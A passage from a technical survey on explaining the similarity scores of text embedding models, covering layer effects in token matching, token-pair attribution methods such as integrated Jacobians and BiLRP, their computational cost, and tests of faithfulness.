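The choice of layer can change which tokens match. Suppose one text is "The bank closed early" and the other mentions both a branch that shut at noon and a river bank. The two "bank" tokens have identical starting vectors, so they match each other. In later layers, "bank" may match "branch" instead, because the context has separated the two meanings of "bank". Ethayarajh found that vectors of the same word in different contexts grow less similar in higher layers, relative to the similarity between random words. The vectors of common words such as "the" and "of" were among those that varied most across contexts, although the meanings of these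 words hardly change.

In decoders, too, early similarity depends partly on the word itself. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, in the early layers, contexts ending in the same token were harder to tell apart than contexts ending in different tokens. For later layers, *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) concludes that vectors from layer 8 onwards can no longer be interpreted in terms of the input vectors.

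Training affects which layer is most informative. Huber and Opitz found that in models trained for similarity, the cosine of the mean vectors agreed best with human ratings at the final layer, sometimes after a steep rise over the last few layers. Models without this training didn't show the same tendency to improve in later layers.

The scoring rule may matter as well. Kulumba and colleagues studied where the signal for recognising authors appears in their models' 23 layers. They ran a passage by the wrong authors through each model, replaced its vectors at one layer with those of a passage by the right authors, ran the remaining layers, and checked whether the score rose. By their criterion, the signal was in place at layer 10 with mean pooling and at layer 16 with MaxSim.

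They attribute the gap to how training corrects the tokens. Mean pooling sends the same correction to every token, so the model has to arrange the whole text early enough for the average to carry the signal. MaxSim corrects only the tokens in a best match, so the model can keep refining individual vectors in later layers. Early in training, the MaxSim model relied on layers 5 to 10, which may reflect matches between identical words. It later shifted to layer 19 and above.

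The exact layer numbers may be unreliable. Replacing all of a passage's vectors at any layer should reproduce the other passage's MaxSim score almost exactly, because the later layers depend almost entirely on those vectors, but replacing them in the lower layers often failed to recover the score. The test also used only 148 sets of passages and concerned authorship rather than meaning. Still, simple features of style, such as word length and punctuation, were about equally easy to read from every model at the same layers, so a layer can contain information that the score barely uses.

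## Can the score be traced back to pairs of input words?

Token-pair attribution, the main alternative to matching token vectors, traces the similarity score back to pairs of input tokens. It can explain a model with any pooling method, including [CLS] and last-token pooling.

### Why the numbers belong to pairs

The simplest similarity model takes one number from each text and multiplies them, so f(x, y) = xy. If x = 3 and y = 4, the score is 12. Setting either number to zero lowers the score by 12. If we credit each number with that drop, the credits add up to 24, twice the score.

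An even split of 6 and 6 has the right total but hides which inputs work together. Suppose each text has two tokens, each represented by one number, and compare two models:

- f(x, y) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂
- g(x, y) = x₁y₂ + x₂y₁

If all four numbers are 1, both models give a score of 2, and an even split gives every token 0.5. These token weights don't show how the models differ, which is that f compares the first token with the first and the second with the second, while g compares the first with the second and the second with the first.

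A first-order attribution gives one number to each input, and a second-order attribution gives one to each pair. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines second-order attribution as attribution applied twice, first to divide the score among the inputs and then to divide each input's share among the inputs it acts with. The method uses the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x∂y, which measures how the effect of x changes as y changes. This derivative is 1 for f = xy and 0 for f = x + y, where the effect of x doesn't depend on y.

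First-order weights are enough for some purposes. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) computes how much each query token contributes to the scores of the top-ranked documents and averages the results. Tokens with low or negative averages are candidates for rewording. The method only has to find weak query words, so it doesn't need to identify the document words they failed to match.

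A linear model's score can be traced directly to pairs of inputs. If the model multiplies each input by a matrix and takes the dot product of the results, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of input numbers (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020, *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*). A mean-pooled score breaks down into last-layer dot products for the same reason. A transformer's earlier layers aren't linear, and the two main attribution methods handle this differently.

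Both methods can be written in the same form. They give each token i of text A a contribution vector uᵢ, with one number for each number in the embedding, which represents the token's share of it. They give each token j of text B a vector vⱼ in the same way. If a text's contribution vectors add up to its embedding e, then:

e(A) · e(B) = (Σᵢ uᵢ) · (Σⱼ vⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ

The attribution matrix is the table of dot products uᵢ · vⱼ. It has the same shape as the similarity matrix, but its entries add up to the score. For cosine similarity, we also divide each entry by the lengths of the two embeddings.

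### Integrated Jacobians

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) uses derivatives to calculate how much each pair of input words contributes to the score. A Siamese encoder runs both texts through the same network, as sentence embedding models usually do. The method extends integrated gradients, a standard first-order method, to two inputs.

1. Choose a reference input that carries no information. Möller and colleagues use a row of padding tokens as long as the text.
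2. Draw a straight line from the reference r to the real input a, and mark N evenly spaced points on it: x(α) = r + α(a − r), with α rising from 1/N to 1.
3. At each point, compute the encoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every embedding number with respect to every input number.
4. Average the N Jacobians to get the integrated Jacobian J_a.
5. Do the same for the other text, b, to get J_b.
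6. Combine them into one number for each pair of input numbers:

A_ij = (a − r_a)_i (J_aᵀ J_b)_ij (b − r_b)_j

7. Add up the entries that belong to the same pair of tokens.

If each token has 768 numbers, two 20-token texts produce about 236 million entries, which the last step sums into a manageable 20-by-20 matrix.

The path is needed because a derivative at the real input can be a poor estimate of a token's total effect. Suppose an encoder turns two input numbers into a one-number embedding by adding the first to the square of the second. "Very cold" has the inputs 1 and 2, so its embedding is 1 + 2² = 5. "Quite chilly" has the inputs 2 and 2, so its embedding is 2 + 2² = 6. The score is the product of the two embeddings, 5 × 6 = 30.

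The derivative of a square is twice the number, so for "cold" it rises from 0 at the reference to 4 at the real input. Its average along the path is 2, which gives "cold" a contribution of 2 × 2 = 4, exactly its part of the embedding. The derivative at the real input would give it 4 × 2 = 8. With the averages, the attribution matrix is:

| | quite | chilly |
|---|---|---|
| **very** | 2 | 4 |
| **cold** | 8 | 16 |

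The four entries add up to 30. In a real model, the averaging also accounts for attention, normalisation and every other step, because the derivatives cover the whole computation.

### What the exact version guarantees

The contributions of a text's tokens add up to the difference between its embedding and the reference's embedding. The whole matrix therefore adds up to:

Σ A_ij = f(a, b) − f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, b) + f(r_a, r_b)

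This equals the score only if the last three terms are zero, that is, if the reference has no similarity to anything. In an ordinary model the reference does have some similarity to other inputs, so Möller and colleagues subtract its embedding from every embedding, which moves the reference to the zero vector.

The subtraction also changes the similarities between real texts, so the model needs further training to give good scores again. Möller and colleagues trained theirs for five passes through the 5,749 sentence pairs in the STS-B training set. They also replaced the cosine with a dot product, because a zero vector can't be scaled to length 1. The best adjusted model had a correlation with human ratings of 0.859 when they compared its embeddings by cosine, against 0.876 for a model with ordinary training.

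The follow-up paper *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2024) brought back the cosine. It argues that the zero vector causes no trouble in practice, since the sampled points stop just short of the reference. The new exact model reached 87.5, and an unshifted model with the same training reached 87.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the explanation is still for the adjusted model, not the one a developer may already be using.

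The average over N points only approximates the true integral, and the error can be measured as the difference between the sum of the matrix and the model's score. Möller and colleagues traced the score back to layer 9 of the 12-layer S-MPNet with an average error of 0.005, using 50 points. Tracing it to layer 7 took 1,000 points for an error of 0.002. For shallower layers, the error had not begun to settle at 2,500 points, the most their hardware allowed. In a 12-layer RoBERTa model, they could trace the score to the input vectors with an error of about 0.01.

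For S-MPNet, the rows and columns of the matrix are labelled with words but represent layer-9 vectors. Nine layers have already mixed context into these vectors, so a pair's value can include the influence of neighbouring words. The method removes this problem only when it traces the score all the way back to the input, which takes the most computation.

Tracing the score only to the last layer of a mean-pooled model adds little to the breakdown into dot products. The step from the last layer to the mean is linear, so every Jacobian on the path is the same. In S-MPNet, 95% of attributions to the last layer were positive, while 38% of those to layer 11 were negative. In one sentence, the negative contribution of the word "poorly" was visible at layers 11 and 7 but not at the last layer.

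Möller and colleagues call the exact attributions "provably correct", but the proof covers only their sum. A matrix that put the whole score in one randomly chosen cell would also have the right sum, so a small error in the sum doesn't show that the individual numbers are right. There is good reason to take those numbers seriously, because they come from true derivatives, but a different reference or a curved path could divide the same score differently.

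### Working with unmodified models

The approximate version leaves the model unchanged, so the three reference terms don't vanish. A padding sequence should have a similarity near 0 to real sentences and near 1 to another padding sequence, which means the matrix sums to roughly the score plus 1.

In one example, Möller and colleagues compare two sentences about a dog chasing a kitten. The score is 0.703, the sentences' similarities to their references are 0.030 and 0.051, and the references' similarity to each other is 0.987. The matrix therefore adds up to 0.703 − 0.030 − 0.051 + 0.987 = 1.609. More than half of that total comes from the reference terms rather than the similarity of the sentences, and there is no way to tell which cells contain it.

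Computing the three reference terms at least shows how large the problem is for each pair of texts. On the STS-B test set, 85.8% of sentences had a similarity to their reference within 0.1 of zero. The term for the two references was below 0.9 in only 6.7% of cases, so the extra 1 is nearly always there.

Möller and colleagues measured how much this distorts the explanations by comparing approximate attributions from the unshifted model with exact ones from the shifted model. For sentence pairs that scored above 0.5, the two versions shared about nine of their ten strongest token pairs at layer 11, and seven or eight at layer 8. The full rankings agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.40 at layer 9, and for very dissimilar sentences the two versions did not agree. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the two models, which the shift and the training introduced.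 Möller and colleagues suggest using the approximate version for a first look and the exact one when the explanation has to be reliable.

The derivation also works when the two encoders are different. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) extended it to CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and captions. They use a black image and a row of padding tokens as references and assume that all three reference terms are close to zero. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the same formula to predict what people look at.

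The two texts must be encoded independently, though. If one text could influence the encoding of the other, as in a cross-encoder, the calculation would no longer split into one Jacobian for each text.

### Hessian × Product

Eberle and colleagues introduced two other methods for similarity models, first for images. The simpler one, Hessian × Product, uses only the derivatives at the real inputs:

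R_ij = xᵢ yⱼ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are input numbers from the two texts, and the Hessian is the table of second derivatives. A pair gets a high number if both inputs are large and the model's output depends on them jointly. Integrated Jacobians would give the same result with a zero reference and a single point on the path.

The numbers add up to the score if the encoder is positively homogeneous, meaning that doubling the input doubles the embedding. Some simple networks have this property, but the encoder in the "very cold" example doesn't. Hessian × Product assigns "very" and "cold" a total of 1 + 8 = 9 and "quite" and "chilly" a total of 2 + 8 = 10, so its matrix adds up to 9 × 10 = 90 instead of the score of 30.

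Layer normalisation causes a more serious problem in transformers. It subtracts the average of a vector's numbers and divides by their spread, so doubling all the numbers leaves the output unchanged. Multiplying each input by its derivative and adding up the results measures how the output changes when all inputs grow in proportion. With layer normalisation the output barely changes, so the total is almost zero.

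*XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that the fraction of the total remaining after the step is ε / (Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the numbers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, one part in 100,000 remains. Vasileiou and Eberle found that, in a BERT-based similarity model, the totals from Hessian × Product were unrelated to the embedding values they should have explained.

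### BiLRP

The second method, BiLRP, replaces plain derivatives with rules that pass a quantity called relevance back through the network. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for explaining classifiers.

1. Take one number of the first text's embedding. Its value is the relevance to distribute.
2. Divide this relevance among the units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed.
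3. Repeat, layer by layer, until the relevance reaches the input tokens.
4. Do the same for every other number in the embedding, and then for the second text.
5. For each embedding number, multiply the relevance of every token in the first text by the relevance of every token in the second. Add up these tables over all embedding numbers.

Step 2 follows the formula:

R_j = Σ_k ( q_jk / Σ_j′ q_j′k ) · R_k

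R_k is the relevance of unit k in the upper layer, and q_jk is how much unit j contributed to it. In the toy example, the embedding of "very cold" has a relevance of 5, of which "very" contributed 1 and the square contributed 4. The square's only input, "cold", receives all 4. BiLRP gives the same matrix as integrated Jacobians in this example, but the two will generally differ in a real transformer.

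Following pairs of units down through the layers soon produces too many pairs to handle. Eberle and colleagues prove that tracing each embedding number separately and multiplying at the end gives exactly the same result. For two texts of 20 tokens each, with 768 numbers per token, this reduces the values handled at every layer from 236 million to about 24 million.

Vasileiou and Eberle adapted BiLRP to transformers with three special rules, which change only the backward calculation and not the model's scores.

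- **Attention:** the rule treats the attention weights as constants. Relevance goes back to the tokens whose values the layer collected, in proportion to the weights.
- **Layer normalisation:** the rule treats the divisor as a constant. The step is then linear and passes on all the relevance it receives.
- **GELU,** the function that bends the signal between the linear steps of many transformers: the rule assigns relevance in proportion to the computed activations.

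The method uses the basic form of step 2 for all other layers. In simple networks, that form gives the same result as Hessian × Product, so the improvement in transformers must come from the special rules.

A word can affect a sentence's embedding by passing on its own value or by changing how much attention other words get. BiLRP's attention rule leaves out the second effect because it holds the attention weights constant. If "not" mainly worked by drawing attention away from "good", BiLRP would give it too little relevance. Integrated Jacobians include this effect because they differentiate the attention weights as well.

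The entries in BiLRP's matrix don't add up exactly to the score in a real transformer. Many layers add a learned constant, called a bias, which doesn't belong to any token. When Vasileiou and Eberle checked BiLRP's totals on 300 samples, the relevance reaching the input rose in line with the embedding values but did not match them exactly. They attribute the remaining gap to the biases.

### Shapley-style methods

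Other methods hide tokens and measure how the score changes, so they need no derivatives. Suppose a score is 0.8 with both "bank" and "branch" present, 0.5 without "bank", 0.6 without "branch" and 0.5 without either. The joint effect of the two words is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2. This is the same four-term formula as for integrated Jacobians, applied to two tokens instead of two whole texts. The result depends on which other tokens are present, so the methods average it over many combinations of those tokens. The weights for the average come from Shapley and Banzhaf values, two ways of dividing a team's winnings among its players in game theory.

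Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, presented such a method, FIxLIP, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It explains the similarity between an image and a caption, with patches of the image serving as its tokens. FIxLIP keeps each token with probability p, records the score, and repeats this for many random combinations. It then fits a formula that predicts the score from the tokens present:

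predicted score = e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the tokens present, and the second runs over all pairs of them, including pairs within the caption or within the image. For two texts, a term for a pair within one text could show that "not" and "good" act together. A matrix of pairs across the texts has no cell for this. A higher p keeps the inputs closer to ordinary ones, which matters because a caption with most of its words hidden may mean very little to the model.

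An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 possible pairs, and Baniecki and colleagues used between about 131,000 and 2.1 million scores for each explanation. Because the two encoders are independent, the researchers could hide parts of the image and caption separately, then combine every version of the image with every version of the caption. About 1,450 versions of each are enough for 2.1 million scores. This made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. For larger inputs, they keep only the pairs among the 72 tokens with the strongest individual effects, or only the 5,880 pairs that join a patch to a caption token. The same approach should work for two texts, although their experiments cover only images and captions.

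### What it costs

Plain matching needs one forward pass for each text and one matrix multiplication. The attribution methods need at least one backward pass for each embedding dimension, and integrated Jacobians repeat these passes at every point on the integration path.

| Method | Passes for each text, with a 768-number embedding | The numbers add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Best matches | 1 forward | MaxSim |
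| Hessian × Product | 1 forward, 768 backward | no reliable total in transformers |
| BiLRP | 1 forward, 768 backward | the score, apart from the biases |
| Integrated Jacobians, 50 points | 50 forward, 38,400 backward | the score (exact version) or about the score plus 1 (approximate version) |

Vasileiou and Eberle took about two minutes to run BiLRP on a pair of sentences with a P100, an older Nvidia graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory. A newer processor would be faster, and many passes can run at once if they fit in memory. For integrated Jacobians, tracing the score back only to layer 9 of 12 also shortens each backward pass to three layers.

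A text's contributions don't depend on the text it is compared with, so a program can store and reuse them. Explaining one query's scores against 100 documents therefore requires passes for 101 texts instead of 200. On the P100, that would still take more than an hour and a half, even if each document were a single sentence. The stored contribution vectors take up no more space than the token vectors of a model like BERT.

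Eberle and colleagues added a layer that projects the embedding to fewer numbers, which reduces the number of backward passes. For short texts, forward-mode differentiation should also reduce the computation needed for integrated Jacobians. It computes the effect of one token on all embedding numbers at once, so a 20-token sentence would need 20 passes at each point instead of 768.

Opitz and colleagues warn that integrated Jacobians require too much computation to be feasible for long texts without further changes. *Xetrieval* (2026) explains single-vector search by breaking the embeddings down into features that people can describe in words, instead of using token pairs.

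### From a full matrix to a short list

The full matrix is too large to read, but if only the strongest pairs are shown, their sum can be very different from the score.

Möller and colleagues took S-MPNet's token-pair attributions for 1,000 sentence pairs, sorted them by size, ignoring the sign, and added them up from the top. The strongest 5% added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. For some sentence pairs, their sum was far more than the score, and for others it was negative. Bringing the standard deviation below 5 points required at least 78% of the token pairs. For two 20-token sentences, that is 312 of the 400 token pairs instead of 20.

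The sums vary so much because large positive and negative contributions cancel. In the follow-up, Möller and colleagues found exact matrices whose positive entries added up to more than 1, the highest possible score, and whose negative entries brought the total back down. An attribution of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that the pair supplied 30% of the similarity.

Shortening the list with MaxAlign or FlowAlign also hides part of the score. In the "very cold" matrix, MaxAlign keeps only cold–chilly, because "very" matches "chilly" and "quite" matches "cold", but neither is matched in return. The kept pair accounts for 16 of the 30 points. The reader sees a sensible pair and can't tell that the other 14 points came from other pairs.

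A program could avoid this by adding a line for the total of the remaining pairs, such as "cold–chilly 16, all other pairs 14". It can also add cells together instead of dropping them. Möller and colleagues let the reader select a phrase in one input and then sum its rows, which shows how the whole phrase interacts with each part of the other input. A program can sum the pieces of a split word in the same way. Möller and colleagues average these pieces in their own analyses, which is reasonable for comparing words, but the entries then no longer add up to the score.

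## Do the pairs pass tests of faithfulness?

Nobody seems to have tested a plain list of best matches directly for faithfulness. The closest evidence comes from tests of the whole similarity matrix, where token similarities identified many of the right pairs but did little better than chance at identifying the words a sentence's embedding depended on most.

### What the tests can show

Most tests of faithfulness take one of three forms.

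- **Known-answer tests** use a model trained on an artificial task in which only certain pairs should matter. An explanation that picks out those pairs works on that task, though not necessarily on ordinary text. The test also assumes that the model solved the task in the intended way.
- **Deletion and insertion tests** change the input and check whether the model reacts as the explanation predicts. They work on any model and any text. But a sentence with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the reaction can come from the damage rather than from the missing words.
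- **Sum tests** compare the total of the explanation with the score. They are cheap and precise, but they can't detect a wrong division of the right total.

The sum test is of little use for judging best matches, because a complete list from a late-interaction model passes by construction and a list from a single-vector model generally fails. The randomisation test that BTI passed is even weaker, because it only checks whether an explanation depends on the trained weights.

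### A model that counts shared nouns

Vasileiou and Eberle built a test with a known answer from the sentence pairs in STS-B. They fine-tuned BERT, with a pooling layer that weights the tokens, to predict how many nouns and proper nouns two sentences share. The right explanation for this model has nonzero values only in the matrix cells that pair a noun in one sentence with the same noun in the other.

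They then computed the cosine similarity between this true matrix and the matrix from each explanation method, and averaged it over sentence pairs.

| Method | Agreement with the true pairs | What the matrix showed |
|---|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 | mainly the shared nouns |
| Token embeddings | 0.67 | identical words of every kind |
| Hessian × Product | 0.62 | a preference for nouns, but many negative values |

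The token embeddings beat Hessian × Product, but a rule that links identical words without running the model could score almost as high as their 0.67. If two sentences share three nouns and four other words, linking all seven would score √(3/7), or about 0.65. The embeddings' matrix behaved much like that rule, since it linked identical words whether or not they were nouns. It therefore did not reflect that the model had learned to ignore everything except nouns.

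How strongly this counts against matching depends on which layer the token vectors come from. Vasileiou and Eberle write only of "token embeddings", and the description of their code, *xai similarity transformers*, doesn't specify a layer either. At the input, identical words have nearly identical vectors in any sentence, so the baseline would link them by design. At the last layer, the fine-tuning could have changed the vectors, so a failure to single out nouns would be stronger evidence against matching. Even there, the pooling layer could filter out "the" by giving it a low weight, which cosines between token vectors wouldn't show.

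The test also scored the whole matrix, not just the best matches. Suppose that in "the dog sleeps" and "the dog barks", the–the and dog–dog have a similarity of 1 and the other seven pairs 0.5. The only true pair is dog–dog, so the whole matrix scores 1/√3.75, or 0.52. Keeping only one best match for each word of the first sentence raises the score to 0.67 because it removes most of the background, though the wrong pair the–the remains. A list of best matches might therefore have scored higher than 0.67 in the real test without being any better at telling nouns from other words.

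The model didn't learn the task perfectly. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the true counts on the training pairs and 0.89 on new ones. On the new pairs, the mean squared error was 0.87, so predictions were typically off by about 0.9 nouns. Some of the disagreement between BiLRP and the "true" pairs may therefore arise because the model really did use other words.

### Adding words back in order of importance

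For their perturbation test, Vasileiou and Eberle used ordinary similarity models and real sentences.

1. They added up each token's interaction scores with all tokens of the other sentence, which gives one importance value per token.
2. They replaced the whole sentence with filler tokens (BERT's mask token, for the BERT-based models).
3. They put the real tokens back in order of importance, 4% at a time.
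4. At each step, they measured the distance between the embedding of the partly restored sentence and that of the original.
5. They repeated this for the other sentence and averaged the results.

If the ranking is good, the distance falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. These are the areas for 1,379 sentence pairs from STS-B:

| Model | Random order | Token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
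|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| Sentence-BERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT (a decoder) | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

BiLRP had the smallest area for every model, from 24% below random order for BERT to 7% below for SGPT. The token embeddings were within 6% of random order and were slightly worse than random for BERT. On 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, the token embeddings were within about 3% of random order, and BiLRP again had the smallest area for all four models.

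This result counts against reading importance off a similarity matrix, but the test doesn't assess pairs. It ranks single tokens, so an explanation could link every word to the wrong partner and still do well. It also ranks them by sums, while a list of best matches uses maxima, and the two can give different results, as they did for "cats" and "sleep".

I also question the outcome it measures. Step 4 measures the distance between two versions of the same sentence, without using the other sentence. A word would therefore count as important if it strongly affected its own sentence's embedding, even if it hardly affected the similarity between the two sentences.

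### How few pairs are enough?

The strongest 5% of S-MPNet's token pairs gave an unreliable total. Möller and colleagues had to include 92% of the pairs to bring the total's standard deviation below 2 percentage points. For two 20-token sentences, that is 368 of the 400 pairs.

A list of best matches for the same sentences has 20 pairs, or 5% of the matrix. Möller and colleagues chose their 5% by the size of each pair's contribution, and there is no obvious reason why pairs chosen by cosine would do better. A few pairs may dominate the score for some sentences, but the list alone doesn't show which sentences.

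### Deleting or replacing words on both sides

Testing a pair requires changing both texts. Kim, Rahimi and Allan (2022), in *Alignment Rationale for Query-Document Relevance*, worked out how to do this for a search model that labels documents as relevant or not. Their tests check two properties of a match between part of a query and part of a document:

- **Sufficiency:** the document is still relevant to that part of the query when only the matched words remain.
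- **Necessity:** the document stops being relevant when some or all of the matched words are gone.

Deleting words can invalidate such a test. One of their examples has the query "Where is SIGIR 2022" (a conference) and the document "SIGIR 2022 will be held in Madrid". To find out what answers "Where is", we might delete the rest of the query. The model then treats "Where is" as a question about the phrase itself and no longer rates the document as relevant, so removing "Madrid" from the document can't change the result.

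Kim and colleagues therefore replace the rest of the query instead of deleting it. The query becomes "Where is CIKM 2022", which names a different conference, and they add "CIKM 2022" to the document so that this part of the query still has a match. They only use replacements that don't make the document relevant by themselves.

To compare the tests, researchers took 3,176 cases from 50 queries and matched each query word either with the same word in the document or with randomly chosen words. The identical pairs should usually score higher than the random ones.

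| Test | Identical words win | Random words win | No difference | Random words pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity, by deletion | 13% | 0% | 87% | 87% |
| Necessity, by replacement | 66% | 2% | 32% | 33% |
| Sufficiency, by deletion | 78% | 0% | 22% | 6% |
| Sufficiency, by replacement | 81% | 1% | 18% | 16% |

With deletion, 87% of random matches passed as necessary (last column), probably because the shortened query had already made the document irrelevant. Anyone who tested only their own pairs would have reported a misleadingly excellent result.

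The gap between deletion and replacement nearly closed when Kim and colleagues used the change in the model's score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Identical words then won 85% of necessity cases with deletion and 86% with replacement, and 97% of sufficiency cases with either. Embedding models output a continuous score, so plain deletion may work better for them than the table suggests.

They also tried an older test that cuts all attention between query and document tokens except between the matched pairs. Random words did better in half the cases, so the test was no better than chance. The random matches that did better contained "." and "?" unusually often. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model may gather information in these tokens and compare the texts through them, which would fit the frequent matches with the full stop in the German ColBERT example.

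Their model reads query and document together, and they assume that identical words are the better match on average. They conclude that most of the tests can rank two matching methods but are too weak to show whether a single match is good or bad. In later work, *Discovering Biases in Information Retrieval Models Using Relevance Thesaurus as Global Explanation* (2024), Kim, Rahimi and Allan object that explaining one query and one document doesn't help predict how the model will treat others. They build a thesaurus of query and document terms meant to hold across texts. By that standard, a pair such as bank–branch would have to raise similarity in new sentences too.

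### Tracing answers to their sources

Best matching is also used to find which words in a source text a chatbot's answer came from. For each token of the answer, the method picks the source tokens with the most similar hidden states (the vectors inside the language model). *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for its own method.

TokenShapley searches the source for passages whose vectors are close to the vector of the text before the answer token. It then checks whether the token after each passage matches the answer token, and divides the credit with Shapley values.

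| Measure | Best matches (Llama 3 / Mistral) | TokenShapley (Llama 3 / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage, QuoteSum | 83.9% / 80.7% | 92.5% / 92.2% |
| Correct passage, Verifiability-Granular | 70.8% / 71.3% | 82.2% / 84.8% |
| Correct entry in a list of random keys and values | 91.0% / 73.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Drop in log-probability after removal | 0.72 / 0.30 | 1.01 / 1.33 |

The three accuracy rows measure whether a method finds where the answer is, which may not be what the model relied on. Best matching's error rates of 9% and 27% on the key–value task are poor, since an ordinary text search solves that task perfectly.

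Only the bottom row reports a test of faithfulness. Xiao and colleagues had the models summarise news articles, removed the sentences that each method identified, and measured how much less likely the same summary became. Removing the best-matching sentences had a smaller effect, especially in Mistral. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of leaving out random sets of sentences, produced the largest drops (1.38 and 1.48), but it optimises this measure.

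The comparison may be somewhat unfair to best matching. The paper that introduced the baseline reported 90.0% on QuoteSum for Mistral, nine points more than Xiao and colleagues got from their own version of it. TokenShapley also relies on nearest vectors, so the results don't show that such vectors are useless. Its advantage probably comes in part from requiring the same token, which suits answers copied from a source better than paraphrases. Generating an answer is also a different computation from scoring two texts, so the results are indirect evidence about similarity models.

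### A proof that attributions can mislead

Token-pair attribution did better than token similarities in the tests above, but it has a limit of its own. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

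- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and for a reference input.
- **Linearity:** if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Integrated Jacobians build on integrated gradients, which has both. The model only has to come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

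A small similarity model shows how this can happen with pairs. Suppose each text is a single number and we compare two encoders, f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x². Both turn 0 into 0 and 1 into 1. For two texts with the input 1, both models give a score of 1, and integrated Jacobians with a reference of 0 assign the pair an attribution of 1 in both. If the first input rises to 1.1, the score rises to 1.1 with f but falls to 0.77 with g. The attribution is identical in both models and has the correct total, but we can't use it to predict even the direction of the change.

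The theorem shows that such methods can fail, not that they fail on every trained model. BiLRP beat random order in all eight of Vasileiou and Eberle's comparisons. The theorem doesn't support best matching either. On a single-vector model, best matching falls outside the theorem's conditions only because its pairs don't add up to the score. For a specific question about a model's behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of running the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

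Opitz and colleagues accept that there may be no single right explanation and suggest treating each method as an independent piece of evidence. For example, they note that several studies using different methods all indicate that similarity models don't take enough account of negation.

It is reasonable to trust a pair that several methods highlight, as long as the methods are independent. BiLRP and integrated Jacobians both work backwards through the same network, and best matching uses vectors from that network too. If all three highlight a pair of identical words, they may share a bias. Changing the words and recording the new similarity score provides more independent support.

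### A deletion test for best matches

Such an experiment would be easy to run on a list of best matches. For token i of text A and token j of text B, the joint effect is:

Dᵢⱼ = s(A, B) − s(A without i, B) − s(A, B without j) + s(A without i, B without j)

This is the four-score formula from the bank and branch example, and it measures how much more j matters when i is present. If the list is faithful in this sense, its pairs should have larger joint effects than other pairs containing the same tokens.

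The test takes little compute because an embedding model encodes the two texts separately. For two 20-token texts, the model encodes each text once in full and 20 times with a different token removed, for 42 encodings in total. Comparing every version of one text with every version of the other gives the joint effects of all 400 token pairs without a backward pass.

With mean pooling and the other vectors held fixed, the toy example gives these joint effects:

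| | kittens | doze | quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cats** | 0.31 | 0.22 | −0.37 |
| **sleep** | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0.30 |

The pair cats–kittens passes the test because it has the largest effect in its row and column. Sleep–doze fails, although its cosine is also 0.8. Deleting "doze" lowers the score by 0.17 when "sleep" is present and by 0.29 when it is absent, so the two words don't depend on each other as the list suggests. Deleting one word from a text of two or three words is a large change, and effects in longer texts should be smaller.

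The result means something different for a late-interaction model. If deleting a token leaves the other vectors unchanged, the joint effect of a best match equals its margin over the runner-up, and every other pair has an effect of zero. In the German example, the margin is 0.055 for Hauptstadt–Hauptstadt but only 0.0012 for "Was" and the full stop. That second pair contributes 0.957 to the document's score, yet the score hardly depends on it, because "von" would replace the full stop with almost the same similarity. A pair can therefore faithfully show where the score came from and still fail a deletion test.

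In a real encoder, deleting a word also changes the vectors of neighbouring words, so the test needs precautions. Words can be replaced instead, but the replacement can also affect the score. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) describes a search for tokens that tend to raise the similarity of sentence pairs when inserted into one of the sentences, so it would be sensible to try several replacements. Comparisons with other kinds of explanation should also remove equal numbers of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes this adjustment when comparing explanations based on single tokens, token pairs and longer spans.

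Brito and Iser's results for MaxSimE concern ease of interpretation, so the closest existing test of faithfulness is by Baniecki and colleagues, for images and captions. They use an explanation to predict which set of k tokens will give the highest score and which the lowest, run the model on those sets, and measure the area between the two curves of score against k. They also check whether predicted and actual scores rank sets of tokens in the same order. The same procedure could test a list of best matches, by predicting each set's score from the listed pairs whose tokens are both in the set.

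## Do the pairs agree with how people match words?

When each text is a single sentence, the pairs agree fairly often with the words people match. In a 2026 study, the best pairs reached an F1 of 0.638 against human word alignments, while pairing words by position alone reached 0.253. Agreement is much lower in long documents. Even high agreement shows only that the pairs are plausible to people, not that they are faithful to how the model computes similarity.

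### How people mark matches

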